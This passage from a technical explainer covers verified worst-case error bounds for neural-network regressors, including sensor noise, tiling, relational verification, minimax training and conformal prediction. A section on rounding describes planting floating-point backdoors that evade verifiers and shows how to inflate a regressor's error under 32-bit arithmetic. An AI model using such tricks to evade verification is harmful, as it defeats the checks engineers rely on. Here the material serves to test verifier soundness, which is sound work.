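| 2 | 441 | 1,681 |
| 4 | 194,481 | 2.8 million |
| 5 | 4.1 million | 116 million |
| 12 | 7.4 × 10^15 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

Halving the spacing in a five-variable problem therefore takes about 28 times as many points. This is why it is better to lay the grid over the state than over the sensor readings. A fuel gauge may have a dozen readings that depend on only four or five physical variables. A grid over the readings would also include combinations that can't occur, such as very different pressures at two sensors at the same depth.

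### Separating sensor noise from the network's own error

Refining the grid doesn't help with sensor error. To deal with it, Zakrzewski adds and subtracts the output for exact readings:

f(m(s) + e) − g(s) = [f(m(s)) − g(s)] + [f(m(s) + e) − f(m(s))]

The left-hand bracket is the noise-free error, which depends only on the state, so the grid can bound it. The right-hand bracket is the effect of noise, which is at most the network's Lipschitz constant times the largest possible size of e. Refining the grid does not change this second bound.

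For the worked network, the noise-free error is at most 0.95. If each sensor may be off by 0.1, the noise adds at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so E is at most 1.35. This bound is exact here, because a reading of (1.1, −0.1) in the state (1, 0) produces an error of 1.35. Usually the sum overestimates E, because the state with the largest noise-free error need not be the one where noise adds the most error.

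The noise-free error calculation assumes that the simulated readings m(s) are exact. If they are only approximate, Zakrzewski recommends widening the noise limits to also cover the difference between simulated and real readings.

### Tiles instead of points

A grid of points needs a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps between them. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, avoid this by dividing the state space into tiles that leave no gaps. For each tile, they

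- find the smallest and largest true values, g_lo and g_hi
- build a box that contains every input the tile can produce
- use a verifier to bound the network's output over that box, from l to u

The error anywhere in the tile is then at most the larger of u − g_lo and g_hi − l.

They tested this on a network that estimates a camera's position on a road from a simulated picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The network has 1,024 inputs, but the picture depends only on the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle. They divided the range of offsets and angles into 960,000 tiles of 0.1 by 0.1. For each tile, they worked out how bright or dark every pixel could become, then solved four MILPs, two for each output. Solving all 3.84 million MILPs took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

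| | Largest error found by sampling | Verified upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Offset (scene units) | 9.12 | 12.66 |
| Viewing angle | 4.08° | 7.13° |

At the suggested scale of about 5 centimetres per unit, the worst offset error lies between 46 and 63 centimetres. For 99 percent of the range of positions, the verified bound is below 13 centimetres. The maps of the bound show that the network does make large errors in most of the regions where the bound is large.

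Some of the gap comes from the method itself. In reality, a tile's pixels get brighter and darker together, but the box lets each one vary separately. The error formula also bounds the output and the true value separately, which overstates the error when they rise together. Even a perfect network would therefore get an error bound equal to the spread of true values in the tile.

The worked network shows how smaller tiles reduce this excess. In the box around (0.5, 0.5), with exact readings and exact output ranges for each tile, the bounds are:

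| Tiles | Side of each tile | Error bound | Excess over the true 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Halving a tile's side halves the excess and quadruples the number of tiles. Larger tiles don't always reduce total solving time. Yang and Rinard's was lowest with tiles of about 0.2 on a side, because larger tiles left many more neurons unstable and made each problem much harder.

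### Enclosing the true model in straight lines

The excess would disappear if a solver could maximise f − g directly, with the same state in both functions. A MILP can do this for a ReLU network only if g and the sensor model m are also piecewise linear, but physical models usually contain squares, sines and products. Sidrane and colleagues therefore bound each nonlinear function above and below with piecewise linear functions. The solver may use any value between these bounds, and the true value is always among them, so the resulting maximum is a valid upper bound on f − g.

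Adding segments tightens the enclosure quickly. A straight line joining two points on the curve x² whose x-values differ by w lies above the curve by at most w²/4. Four equal segments between x = 1 and x = 15 are each 3.5 wide, so the excess is at most 3.1, or 1.4 percent of the range of x² over that interval.

Their main example is an aircraft fuel gauge based on a measurement model from Zakrzewski's later work. The state consists of the fuel mass, the roll and pitch of the aircraft, and the outside air pressure. A network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 ReLUs estimates the mass from nine pressure sensors and three acceleration readings. The pressure at a sensor depends on the height of fuel above it, which depends on the shape of the tank. No formula for that height was available, so they used a table computed from a design model. The table split the problem into 7,488 cells, although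 the method does not need a grid in principle.

The method enclosed the nonlinear functions once for the whole input range and reused the result in every cell. Verification took 1.52 hours on 148 processor cores. The largest verified error was about 15 percent, and most cells had a bound between 5 and 10 percent.

Random sampling, with 63,000 samples for each band of fuel mass, found much smaller errors than the verified bounds. Either the enclosure was loose or the sampling had missed the worst cases. To find out which, the researchers ran the state and noise that the solver had returned for each cell through the original nonlinear model. The resulting errors were close to the verified bounds, so the network can make errors that large, and random sampling over so many noisy readings had missed them.

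The noise in this model is Gaussian and therefore unbounded, so Sidrane and colleagues cut it off at three standard deviations. All twelve readings stay within their cut-offs 96.81 percent of the time, and the bound does not apply to the other 3.19 percent. Extending the cut-off to four standard deviations would cover 99.92 percent but would probably raise the bound, a trade-off that doesn't arise for sensors with fixed error limits.

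### Refining only where the function bends

Straight-line enclosures work best on small regions, but dividing the whole range finely wastes computation where the true function is nearly straight. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec et al., 2025) divides the range only where necessary. Its networks approximate known equations of motion, so g is available everywhere and the inputs are exact.

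At the centre c of each cell, they replace g with its tangent, the first-order Taylor approximation. They also compute limits r_lo and r_hi on the remainder, the difference between g and the tangent anywhere in the cell. With one variable and a tolerance τ, the network is accurate throughout the cell if no s in it satisfies either of these conditions:

g(c) + g′(c)(s − c) + r_hi − f(s) ≥ τ

f(s) − g(c) − g′(c)(s − c) − r_lo ≥ τ

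Both conditions are linear in s except for the ReLU network, so an ordinary network verifier, in this case Marabou, can check them. If Marabou finds a suspect point, the method calculates the true error there. If that error exceeds τ, the point is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the tangent was too crude, so the method splits the cell in two and checks again. It tests which variable contributes most to the tangent's inaccuracy and splits along that one. Only cells that need further work are split, so the others stay large.

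Using tangents can take far fewer cells than tiling. Suppose that g(s) = s² for s between 0 and 1, and that g must be confined to a band at most 0.05 wide in every cell. Tiling, which sets a constant upper and lower limit in each cell, takes 40 equal cells, while using tangents takes four. If seven variables all behaved this way, tiling would take about 160 billion cells and using tangents would take 16,384.

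The largest problem they certified from known equations was a seven-variable model of a low-thrust spacecraft. Verifying a network with three layers of 64 neurons took 94.5 seconds on a desktop processor. dReal, a solver that works directly on the nonlinear equations, had not finished after an hour. For a one-variable water tank and a network of the same size, their method took 0.56 seconds and dReal took 459 seconds.

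Another of their tests shows the difference between average and worst-case error. They trained a network to predict 50 successive states of a simple system and measured a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, or a typical error of about 0.045. The verifier still found 29 counterexamples with errors above the tolerance of 0.1. Unlike a verifier that stops at its first counterexample, it also identified where the network can be trusted, certifying 99.03 percent of the input range.

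The computation required depends on the reference as well as on the number of variables. The researchers compared a compressed network with the 4.2-million-parameter network it was meant to replace. This reference had only a few inputs but a great many bends, and verification to a tolerance of 0.6 took 89 hours and about 3.5 million cells.

### Comparing every pair of nearby inputs

These methods sharpen the noise-free error. For the effect of noise, Zakrzewski's Lipschitz bound can be far too high, and global robustness offers a more precise measure. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it over an input range Ω. A network output is globally robust, with input limit eps and output limit δ, if

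|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for all x and x′ in Ω with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ eps

This extends the output deviation D from one nominal input to all of them. It doesn't require a reference value, and for that reason it says nothing about accuracy: a network that always returns the same number satisfies it with δ = 0. But if Ω contains all the readings, with and without noise, then

E ≤ (largest noise-free error) + δ

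Global robustness is harder to verify than local robustness because both x and x′ can vary. Verifiers therefore use two copies of the network, one for each input. Bounding the copies separately gives a loose bound on the output difference. In the worked example, the network's output ranges from 0 to 2 over the unit square, so separate bounds would allow a difference of 2 even between neighbouring inputs.

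It is better to follow the differences through the layers. Let Δa be the difference between the inputs to the same neuron in the two copies, and Δh the difference between its outputs. If Δa lies between L < 0 and U > 0, then

Δh ≤ U (Δa − L) / (U − L)

and a similar line bounds Δh from below. For the worked network with eps = 0.1, both neurons have Δa between −0.2 and 0.2. The upper lines are 0.5 Δa + 0.1, and substitution gives

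f(x) − f(x′) ≤ 1.5 Δx1 − 0.5 Δx2 + 0.3 ≤ 0.5

This holds for every pair of nearby inputs in the square. The true maximum is 0.4.

Earlier branch-and-bound methods for comparing several runs of a network split on whether a neuron is on or off in one copy. Fukuda and colleagues' method, SABRE, splits on the sign of Δa instead. In the worked network, splitting on the second neuron is enough to prove a bound of 0.4. If its Δa is negative or zero, its Δh can't be positive, and the other neuron contributes at most 0.4. If its Δa is positive, its Δh is at most Δa, and the bound becomes 2 Δx1 + 0.2, which is also at most 0.4.

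In larger networks, the order of splitting matters, as it does for ordinary verification. SABRE uses the dual form of the problem to estimate how much each split would tighten the bound, with little extra computation. On 817 problems from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu and several image classifiers, it solved more instances, and faster, than methods that split individual neurons. These problems do not closely resemble sensor-based regression.

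SABRE is sound but incomplete, and more splitting can't make it complete. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation differs by Δa = 0.1 between the two copies. If the neuron is on in both copies, its output difference Δh is 0.1, and if it is off in both, Δh is 0. The sign of Δa doesn't determine which case applies, so the bound on Δh always has some slack. A MILP could encode both copies exactly, but it would need up to two binary variables per neuron, and few of these could be dropped because few neurons are stable over a whole operating range.

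### Training for the smallest maximum

When the true function is available everywhere, training as well as verification can target the largest error. In *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, Bemporad (2026) fits a network by minimising the maximum absolute error (minimax regression). Wong and colleagues' robust training of the fuel-injection network penalised a proved bound around each training example, whereas Bemporad penalises errors at individual points and keeps adding the points where the network has the largest error.

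The maximum of many errors is awkward to minimise, because its slope jumps whenever a different point becomes the worst. Bemporad replaces it with a smooth approximation. With r_k for the error at training point k, the loss is

(1/γ) × log( the sum over k of [exp(γ r_k) + exp(−γ r_k)] )

The exponentials make the largest error dominate the sum, so the loss approaches that error as γ grows. For errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 with γ = 10, the loss is 0.504. The largest error has about 63 times as much influence on training as each of the smaller ones, compared with five times under mean squared error.

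After each fit, Bemporad uses an optimiser to search the whole input range for the point with the largest error, then adds that point and its true value to the training data and fits the network again. The worst error can rise from one round to the next, so Bemporad keeps the network with the smallest worst error from any round.

One example replaces a controller that has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Its output depends on four inputs. Bemporad compared three ways of training the same network:

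| Training | Samples | Mean squared error | Largest error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, random samples | 100,000 | 0.00062 | 0.399 |
| Smooth maximum, random samples | 100,000 | 0.00053 | 0.398 |
| Smooth maximum, with worst points added | 2,000 | 0.00029 | 0.065 |

Adding the worst points cut the largest error by a factor of six and halved the mean squared error, but took 37 minutes instead of just over one. The smooth maximum made almost no difference on its own. This may be partly because, with γ = 10, it gives an error of 0.4 only about seven times the relative weight that squared error would, which has little effect among 100,000 samples.

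An engineer can treat the remaining error as a disturbance and check that the control system tolerates one of that size. A single bound may be too cautious for most of the range, so Bemporad fits a second function that tracks how the error varies with the input. An optimiser then finds how much this function must be scaled up to bound the error over the whole range.

These figures are guarantees only if the optimiser, DIRECT, finds the true maximum. DIRECT repeatedly divides the input range and evaluates the more promising parts. Bemporad proves that, for functions with limited slopes, it comes within any chosen tolerance of the maximum after enough evaluations, but the proof doesn't give the number needed. The experiments allowed at most 2,000 evaluations per search. An even grid of that many points over four inputs would have fewer than seven along each axis. The figure of 0.065 is therefore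 the largest error found and a lower bound on E, and a sound verifier would have to confirm that it is the maximum. Bemporad acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the optimiser and that the search scales poorly with the number of inputs.

### Limits instead of reference values

Some questions about a whole range don't require a reference function at all. Giraud and colleagues, whose networks choose generator settings for power grids, measure how far a quantity c breaks its operating limits:

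violation = the largest of 0, c − c_max and c_min − c

Constraint violation measures how far an output goes beyond its limit, not how far it is from the correct value. If a generator's limit is 5 units and the cheapest safe setting is 3, an output of 4.9 has an error of 1.9 but a violation of zero, so a network with zero violation hasn't necessarily found the best settings. Because the limits apply in every condition, measuring violation doesn't require solving the original problem at every point in the range.

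The input range is one large box in which each load can be anywhere from 60 to 100 percent of its nominal value, independently of the others. On the 793-node grid, which has 503 loads, the box includes cases in which half the loads are at their minimum and the other half at their maximum. The 5,000 test cases contain few such patterns because their generated loads tend to rise and fall together.

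With ordinary training, the network that predicts voltages had an active-power violation of 0.75 per unit on the test data, but the verified bound was 3,820 per unit. If one unit is 100 megawatts, as is usual for such test grids, that bound is about 29 times the grid's total nominal load. It is the lowest upper limit the verifier had proved when its time ran out, and nobody observed a violation that large.

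Computing power from voltages makes the early bounds especially loose. The current in a line equals the voltage difference between its ends multiplied by its admittance, a measure of how easily the line conducts. Suppose the admittance is 100 per unit and the verifier can only bound each voltage between 0.95 and 1.05. If it treats the two voltages as independent, the difference can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1 and the current anything from −10 to 10, even if the two voltages the network outputs are always nearly equal.

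Power is voltage times current, and bounding this product adds more slack. CROWN needs linear bounds on the product, and the standard ones, called McCormick relaxations, can be off by a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. With a voltage range 0.1 wide and a current range 20 wide, the error can reach 0.5 per unit for a single product. Halving both ranges would reduce it to 0.125 per unit.

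Giraud and colleagues add the bounds to training in stages. For the first 50 passes through the data, they use only the ordinary loss. They then penalise the bounds on voltage and current violations. After 300 passes they add the bounds on generator power, because by then the narrower voltage and current ranges have made these bounds tight enough to be useful. They recompute the relaxations every 50 passes so that the tighter ranges take effect.

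With these penalties, the verified violation fell to 4.66 per unit, but training took 42 percent longer. Under the same assumption about units, the new bound is 466 megawatts, about 3.5 percent of the nominal load. This bound is too large to show that the settings are safe, but it limits how much correction they could need.

The choice of network outputs also determines which limits a verifier can check. In Giraud and colleagues' alternative design, the network predicts the generators' power and voltage settings, and a conventional solver calculates the rest of the grid's state. The solver ensures that supply matches demand, which the voltage network achieves only approximately. But the solver is iterative, and CROWN can't propagate bounds through it, so the researchers could verify only the generator limits that apply directly to the network's outputs. Training with bounds reduced the verified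 active-power violations by at least 55 percent, but line flows had no guarantee.

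## What a verified error bound does not cover

A verified bound is a theorem about a mathematical model that consists of a network computed with real numbers, a stated set of input errors and a stated reference value. It applies to a real device only as far as the model matches the device. Engineers can correct or allow for most mismatches, often by widening the bound.

### Rounding in the deployed network

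Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format can't represent every whole number above 2^24 (about 16.8 million), so adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again. The order of operations therefore matters. Working from left to right in this format:

1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 = 2

2^24 + 1 + 1 − 2^24 = 0

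Numerical libraries and GPUs choose their own order, which can change with the hardware or with the number of inputs processed together.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs that contradict a complete verifier's results. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the network's real-number output, while a practically sound one bounds whatever the deployed network outputs.

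To test existing tools, the researchers added backdoors to a handwritten-digit classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel. Each backdoor contains a neuron that computes a sum like those above, and the result determines whether the network classifies normally or wrongly. One type of backdoor responds to the number format, and three respond to the order of addition. With a backdoor triggered by 32-bit arithmetic, the network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. With one order-based backdoor, the network's accuracy on a GPU was 0.11 percent when PyTorch processed one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten at a time.

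The researchers then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images:

| Trigger | Configurations that found the backdoor every time |
|---|---|
| Number format | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 10 |

The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight software and hardware settings tested, so that threat remains hypothetical. The format backdoor did activate, and every configuration failed to detect it.

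### How far this carries over to regression

The accuracy figures apply only to classifiers, but the mechanism works equally well in a regressor. Let d = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, computed from left to right, and add 10 (1 − d) to the output of the worked network:

f(x) = 2 max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

In real arithmetic, d is 1 and the addition does not change the output. For inputs within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5) and a reference value of 0.05, the worst-case error E is still 0.35. In 32-bit arithmetic, d is 0, so every output rises by 10 and E becomes 10.35.

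Someone has to design such a network, and ordinary training seems to produce much smaller rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) looked for rounding failures in three naturally trained image classifiers that a certifier had checked with exact arithmetic. It found none around ordinary test images at the standard perturbation sizes. The only failures it found were around specially constructed images, with perturbations between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6.

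Murray then added one million to every neuron in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but the search now found counterexamples to 24 of 9,549 robustness certificates.

Rounding changes a classifier's answer only near a decision boundary, whereas it can shift a regressor's output anywhere. The triangle inequality gives a simple correction:

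worst-case error of the deployed network ≤ E + ρ

Here ρ is the largest difference, over the perturbation box, between the deployed network's output and the output computed in exact real arithmetic. It is usually tiny. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10^−7 apart, while the smallest gap between verified and test error on the large power grid was 0.00006, about 500 times that spacing. But ρ still needs a proven bound, because large weights whose contributions cancel can make it far bigger.

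Murray bounds the output's rounding error over a whole region of inputs, in milliseconds per input. The experiments cover only classifiers and Euclidean distance, but such a bound should also work for a regressor if the Euclidean ball contains the input box.

Engineers can also fix the number format and the order of operations on the device, then have the verifier follow both exactly. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, is another option. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the standard language for verification queries that makes the number format explicit. The previous version could not specify it.

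### Rounding inside the verifier

The verifier's own calculations also contain rounding errors. Outward rounding keeps the bounds valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For example, an upper bound of 0.4121 becomes 0.413 when rounded to three decimal places. The interval then contains the real-number result, however many operations the calculation takes. Ladner and colleagues list floating-point soundness on ordinary processors as a feature of PyRAT.

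Outward rounding guarantees that the computed interval contains the deployed result only if the device adds in the same order as the verifier. In the first sum above, no step needs rounding, so the interval contains only 2, but a device that uses the second order outputs 0.

General-purpose MILP solvers also accept tiny violations of their constraints. Suppose a neuron's upper limit U is 1,000 and the solver accepts r = 0.000001 as zero. The constraint h ≤ U r then lets a neuron that should be off output 0.001. This slack can only raise the computed maximum, so an upper bound stays valid. The solver's rounding errors are more dangerous, because they can lower the bound or make the solver discard a case that contains the maximum. *No Soundness in the Real World* tested verifiers on a network designed to provoke such errors. Three verifier configurations gave wrong results, a fourth crashed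 with a solver error, and five others detected the network.

A separate program can check the final bound without trusting the solver. It takes the solver's multipliers for each remaining case, recomputes the bound with outward rounding, and confirms that the cases cover the whole box. In the dual method, any choice of multipliers gives a valid upper bound, so poor multipliers make the bound looser but not false.

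### Tolerances on counterexamples

Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small tolerance, which changed the problem being verified. If each input of the worked network may violate its limit by 0.0001, the point (0.6001, 0.3999) is allowed, and its output is 0.4004. One tool could then correctly prove that the output never exceeds 0.4002 within the stated limits, another could report this point as a counterexample, and the rules could allow both answers.

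That is why the 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. They allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on outputs because the tools' arithmetic differs slightly. A tool can earn full points for reporting that the output reaches 0.40005 at (0.6, 0.4), even though the reference software computes 0.4 there. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference software also rounds, so a borderline case might come out differently on another machine.

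A tolerance of 0.0001 may be too large for a particular regressor, because it exceeds the smallest gaps measured on the large grid. It is safer to run a counterexample through the deployed code, and to require the verified bound to be more than ρ below the acceptable error.

### Input errors that depend on each other

Sensors that share a power supply or a calibration may drift together. The perturbation box then includes combinations of sensor errors that never occur, so the bound is valid but pessimistic.

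Suppose the worked network's two sensors measure the same quantity, whose value is 0.5. Each may be off by 0.1, but a shared calibration keeps their errors within 0.05 of each other. The worst point in the box, (0.6, 0.4), needs errors that differ by 0.2, so it is no longer possible. Two linear constraints express this:

x1 − x2 ≤ 0.05 and x2 − x1 ≤ 0.05

The largest output is now 0.25, at (0.6, 0.55), and E falls from 0.35 to 0.20. Other limits on the difference give:

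| Largest difference between the errors | Largest output | E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the full box) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A MILP can include linear constraints on the input directly. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) takes the input set to be any region bounded by linear inequalities, such as a box.

Bound propagation can use them too. The constraints restrict the first neuron's input to the range from −0.05 to 0.05, and CROWN's substitution then gives

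f(x) ≤ 1.5 x1 − 0.5 x2 − 0.35

Over the full box, the right-hand side reaches 0.35. A multiplier can bring in the constraint, as in β-CROWN. Subtracting half of x1 − x2 − 0.05, which is never positive for a permitted input, cancels x2:

f(x) ≤ x1 − 0.325 ≤ 0.275

This proves that E is at most 0.225, close to the exact 0.20. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with one constraint, the best multiplier is always zero or a value that cancels one input's coefficient, so a computer can find it by sorting the candidates. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to ten iterations. The method is designed for constraints that arise during branch and bound, but it also accepts others.

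The constraints have to hold for every reading. A correlation of 0.95 between two sensors' errors makes large differences rare but doesn't rule them out. When both sensors measure the same quantity, software can enforce a limit of 0.05 on the difference between their readings by rejecting any pair that exceeds it.

Shared errors don't always reduce E. For the earlier model that averages 100 voltmeters, requiring the errors to be close together still allows the worst case, so E stays the same.

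### Boxes that are too small

An input set that omits real errors is more dangerous than one that includes impossible ones. If an engineer verifies the network in the worked example with a limit of 0.05 on each input, the solver proves that E is 0.15. But if ageing sensors can be off by 0.1, E is actually 0.35. The proof is valid, but it covers the wrong input set, and more precise arithmetic won't reveal the mistake. In the grid study, the angle limit was slightly narrower than the sensor specification, which is a mild example of this mistake.

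The input limits should cover every error the specification permits, including the effects of heat and age. Solving the inverse problem is a useful second check because it gives the accuracy that the sensors must keep throughout their service life.

### Errors in the reference values

An error in the reference value changes E by at most the same amount, so adding the reference instrument's error limit to E gives a safe bound. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but leaves any constant bias unchanged.

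A simulator can be wrong about the sensor readings, the true value, or both. Zakrzewski stresses that the bounds for a fuel-gauging network hold only relative to the simulation behind them. Widening the input limits can account for inaccurate simulated readings, as mentioned earlier, but it also increases the error bound E. For the worked network, allowing for a simulator error of up to 0.02 in each reading raises the input limit from 0.1 to 0.12 and E from 0.35 to 0.43.

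They also don't cover mistakes in the simulated true value. If the tank model overstates the fuel by 50 kilograms at some angle, that error needs its own allowance:

total error ≤ (verified error against the simulator) + (largest error in the simulator's true value)

Held-out tests won't reveal the simulator's errors if their data come from the same simulator, because the network has learned those errors and the test data contain them too. Zakrzewski suggests that certification may have to include the simulation model and the physical sensors as well as the network. Interpolation also introduces error, since the method verifies the network against look-up tables that only approximate the underlying physics.

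### New operating points

Bounds around recorded cases don't cover new operating points, and the whole-range methods described earlier need a reference function that may not be available.

A verifier can bound the effect of sensor error while the network is in use. If each sensor reading is within eps of the exact value, the exact inputs lie in a box extending eps to either side of the readings. The verifier can bound the network's output over that box, and the resulting range must include the output that the exact inputs would have produced. This accounts for sensor error at any operating point, but not for the network's own error, because the true value of the quantity it predicts is unknown. Conformal prediction can estimate the network's error from held-out data.

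### Conformal prediction with verified bounds

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval for the next true value. In its simplest form for a regressor, it uses n calibration cases kept out of training and computes |f(x) − y| for each. With 99 cases and a target of 90 percent, let q be the 90th smallest error. The interval for a new case is

from f(x) − q to f(x) + q

The argument requires only that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest.

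This fails if the new input contains sensor errors that the calibration inputs lacked. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives two ways to repair it with verified output bounds.

Their first method verifies each new input as it arrives. If l and u are the verified limits on the output over the box around the received reading, the interval becomes

from l − q to u + q

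The output for the exact input lies between l and u, and the true value is within q of that output with at least 90 percent probability. The interval from l − q to u + q therefore contains the true value with at least that probability. For the worked network, suppose q is 0.06 and the received reading is (0.5, 0.5). The exact output range is 0 to 0.4, so the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.46. CROWN's looser upper limit of 0.5 raises the top of the interval to 0.56, which makes it less useful, but the 90 percent guarantee still holds.

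The second method runs the verifier during calibration instead. It replaces each calibration error with a verified upper bound on the worst-case error in that case's box, then takes q from those larger values. The device needs no verifier afterwards, but any change in the sensor limits requires a new calibration.

Both methods lead to the same statement. For any sensor error within the limits,

probability that the interval contains the true value ≥ 1 − α

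where α is the permitted failure rate, here 10 percent. The guarantee is worst-case over sensor errors but only average over operating conditions. A 90 percent interval could fail on most cloudy days if it rarely failed on sunny ones. It also doesn't limit how far outside the interval the true value may be.

The 90 percent probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so the success rate of any one calibrated system can be higher or lower. With 99 calibration cases, that rate typically varies by about 3 percentage points around 90 percent, and with 2,000 cases by about 0.7. A change such as many new solar panels on a grid can break exchangeability, and the engineer must then calibrate again. Errors in the calibration labels also matter, because the guarantee applies to the value that would be recorded, which may differ from the true one.

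### Results for regression

Jeary and colleagues tested their methods on three simulated games in which several agents move around a plane. Networks estimated a low and a high quantile of the total reward over five steps, and the calibration widened the range between them. The researchers used 1,000 cases for training, 2,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing, with CROWN supplying the bounds. They perturbed the test inputs with a single gradient step, limited in the infinity norm. For one game, the share of true values inside the interval and the interval's average length were:

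| Limit on each input | Ordinary conformal | Verified at use | Verified at calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.1% / 0.480 | 92.8% / 0.605 | 91.0% / 0.534 |
| 0.02 | 83.4% / 0.484 | 95.1% / 0.673 | 92.3% / 0.606 |
| 0.04 | 74.5% / 0.490 | 98.5% / 0.855 | 96.6% / 0.806 |

Coverage for ordinary intervals fell as the perturbations grew. In all three games, both verified methods kept coverage above 90 percent, the target in the study's image experiments. At the largest perturbation, the intervals verified at use were about 74 percent longer than the ordinary ones. Their coverage of 98.5 percent suggests they were longer than necessary, partly because CROWN's bounds are loose and partly because a single gradient step may miss the worst perturbation.

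### Later conformal methods

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) notes that robust prediction sets can be too conservative on clean data. Its alternative keeps the ordinary prediction sets and uses extra held-out data to bound how much an attack can change their coverage.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, avoid verifiers, which they consider limited to simpler models and small perturbations. They add random Gaussian noise to each input once, run the network once, and calibrate to a stricter target. The method also works for regression. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, σ for the standard deviation of the noise and r for the largest Euclidean perturbation, the stricter target is

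Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ )

Suppose 25 inputs each have a limit of 0.05, so that a corner of the box is 0.25 from its centre. With a noise level of σ = 0.5, a 90 percent guarantee requires calibration to about 96.3 percent. That much noise may be tolerable in an image, but it would swamp a sensor reading scaled from 0 to 1. Reducing σ to 0.05 lowers the permitted failure rate during calibration to less than one in a billion, which no realistic calibration set can support. Verified bounds therefore look like the better choice for a small regressor with accurate sensors.

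*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a similar idea to reduce the computation needed to certify a classifier's robustness. On one image benchmark, its method cuts the certification step from 1,950 runs of the network to one, but allows false approvals on up to 5 percent of inputs on average. The guarantee doesn't hold for any particular input or class. It also defines failure as a changed label, so applying it to a regressor would require a new definition.

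According to Ladner and colleagues, the general verification tool NNV and its successor n2v both include a conformal method, which is probabilistic, alongside their exact ones. An engineer who uses either tool should check which method produced a result before calling it a worst-case bound.
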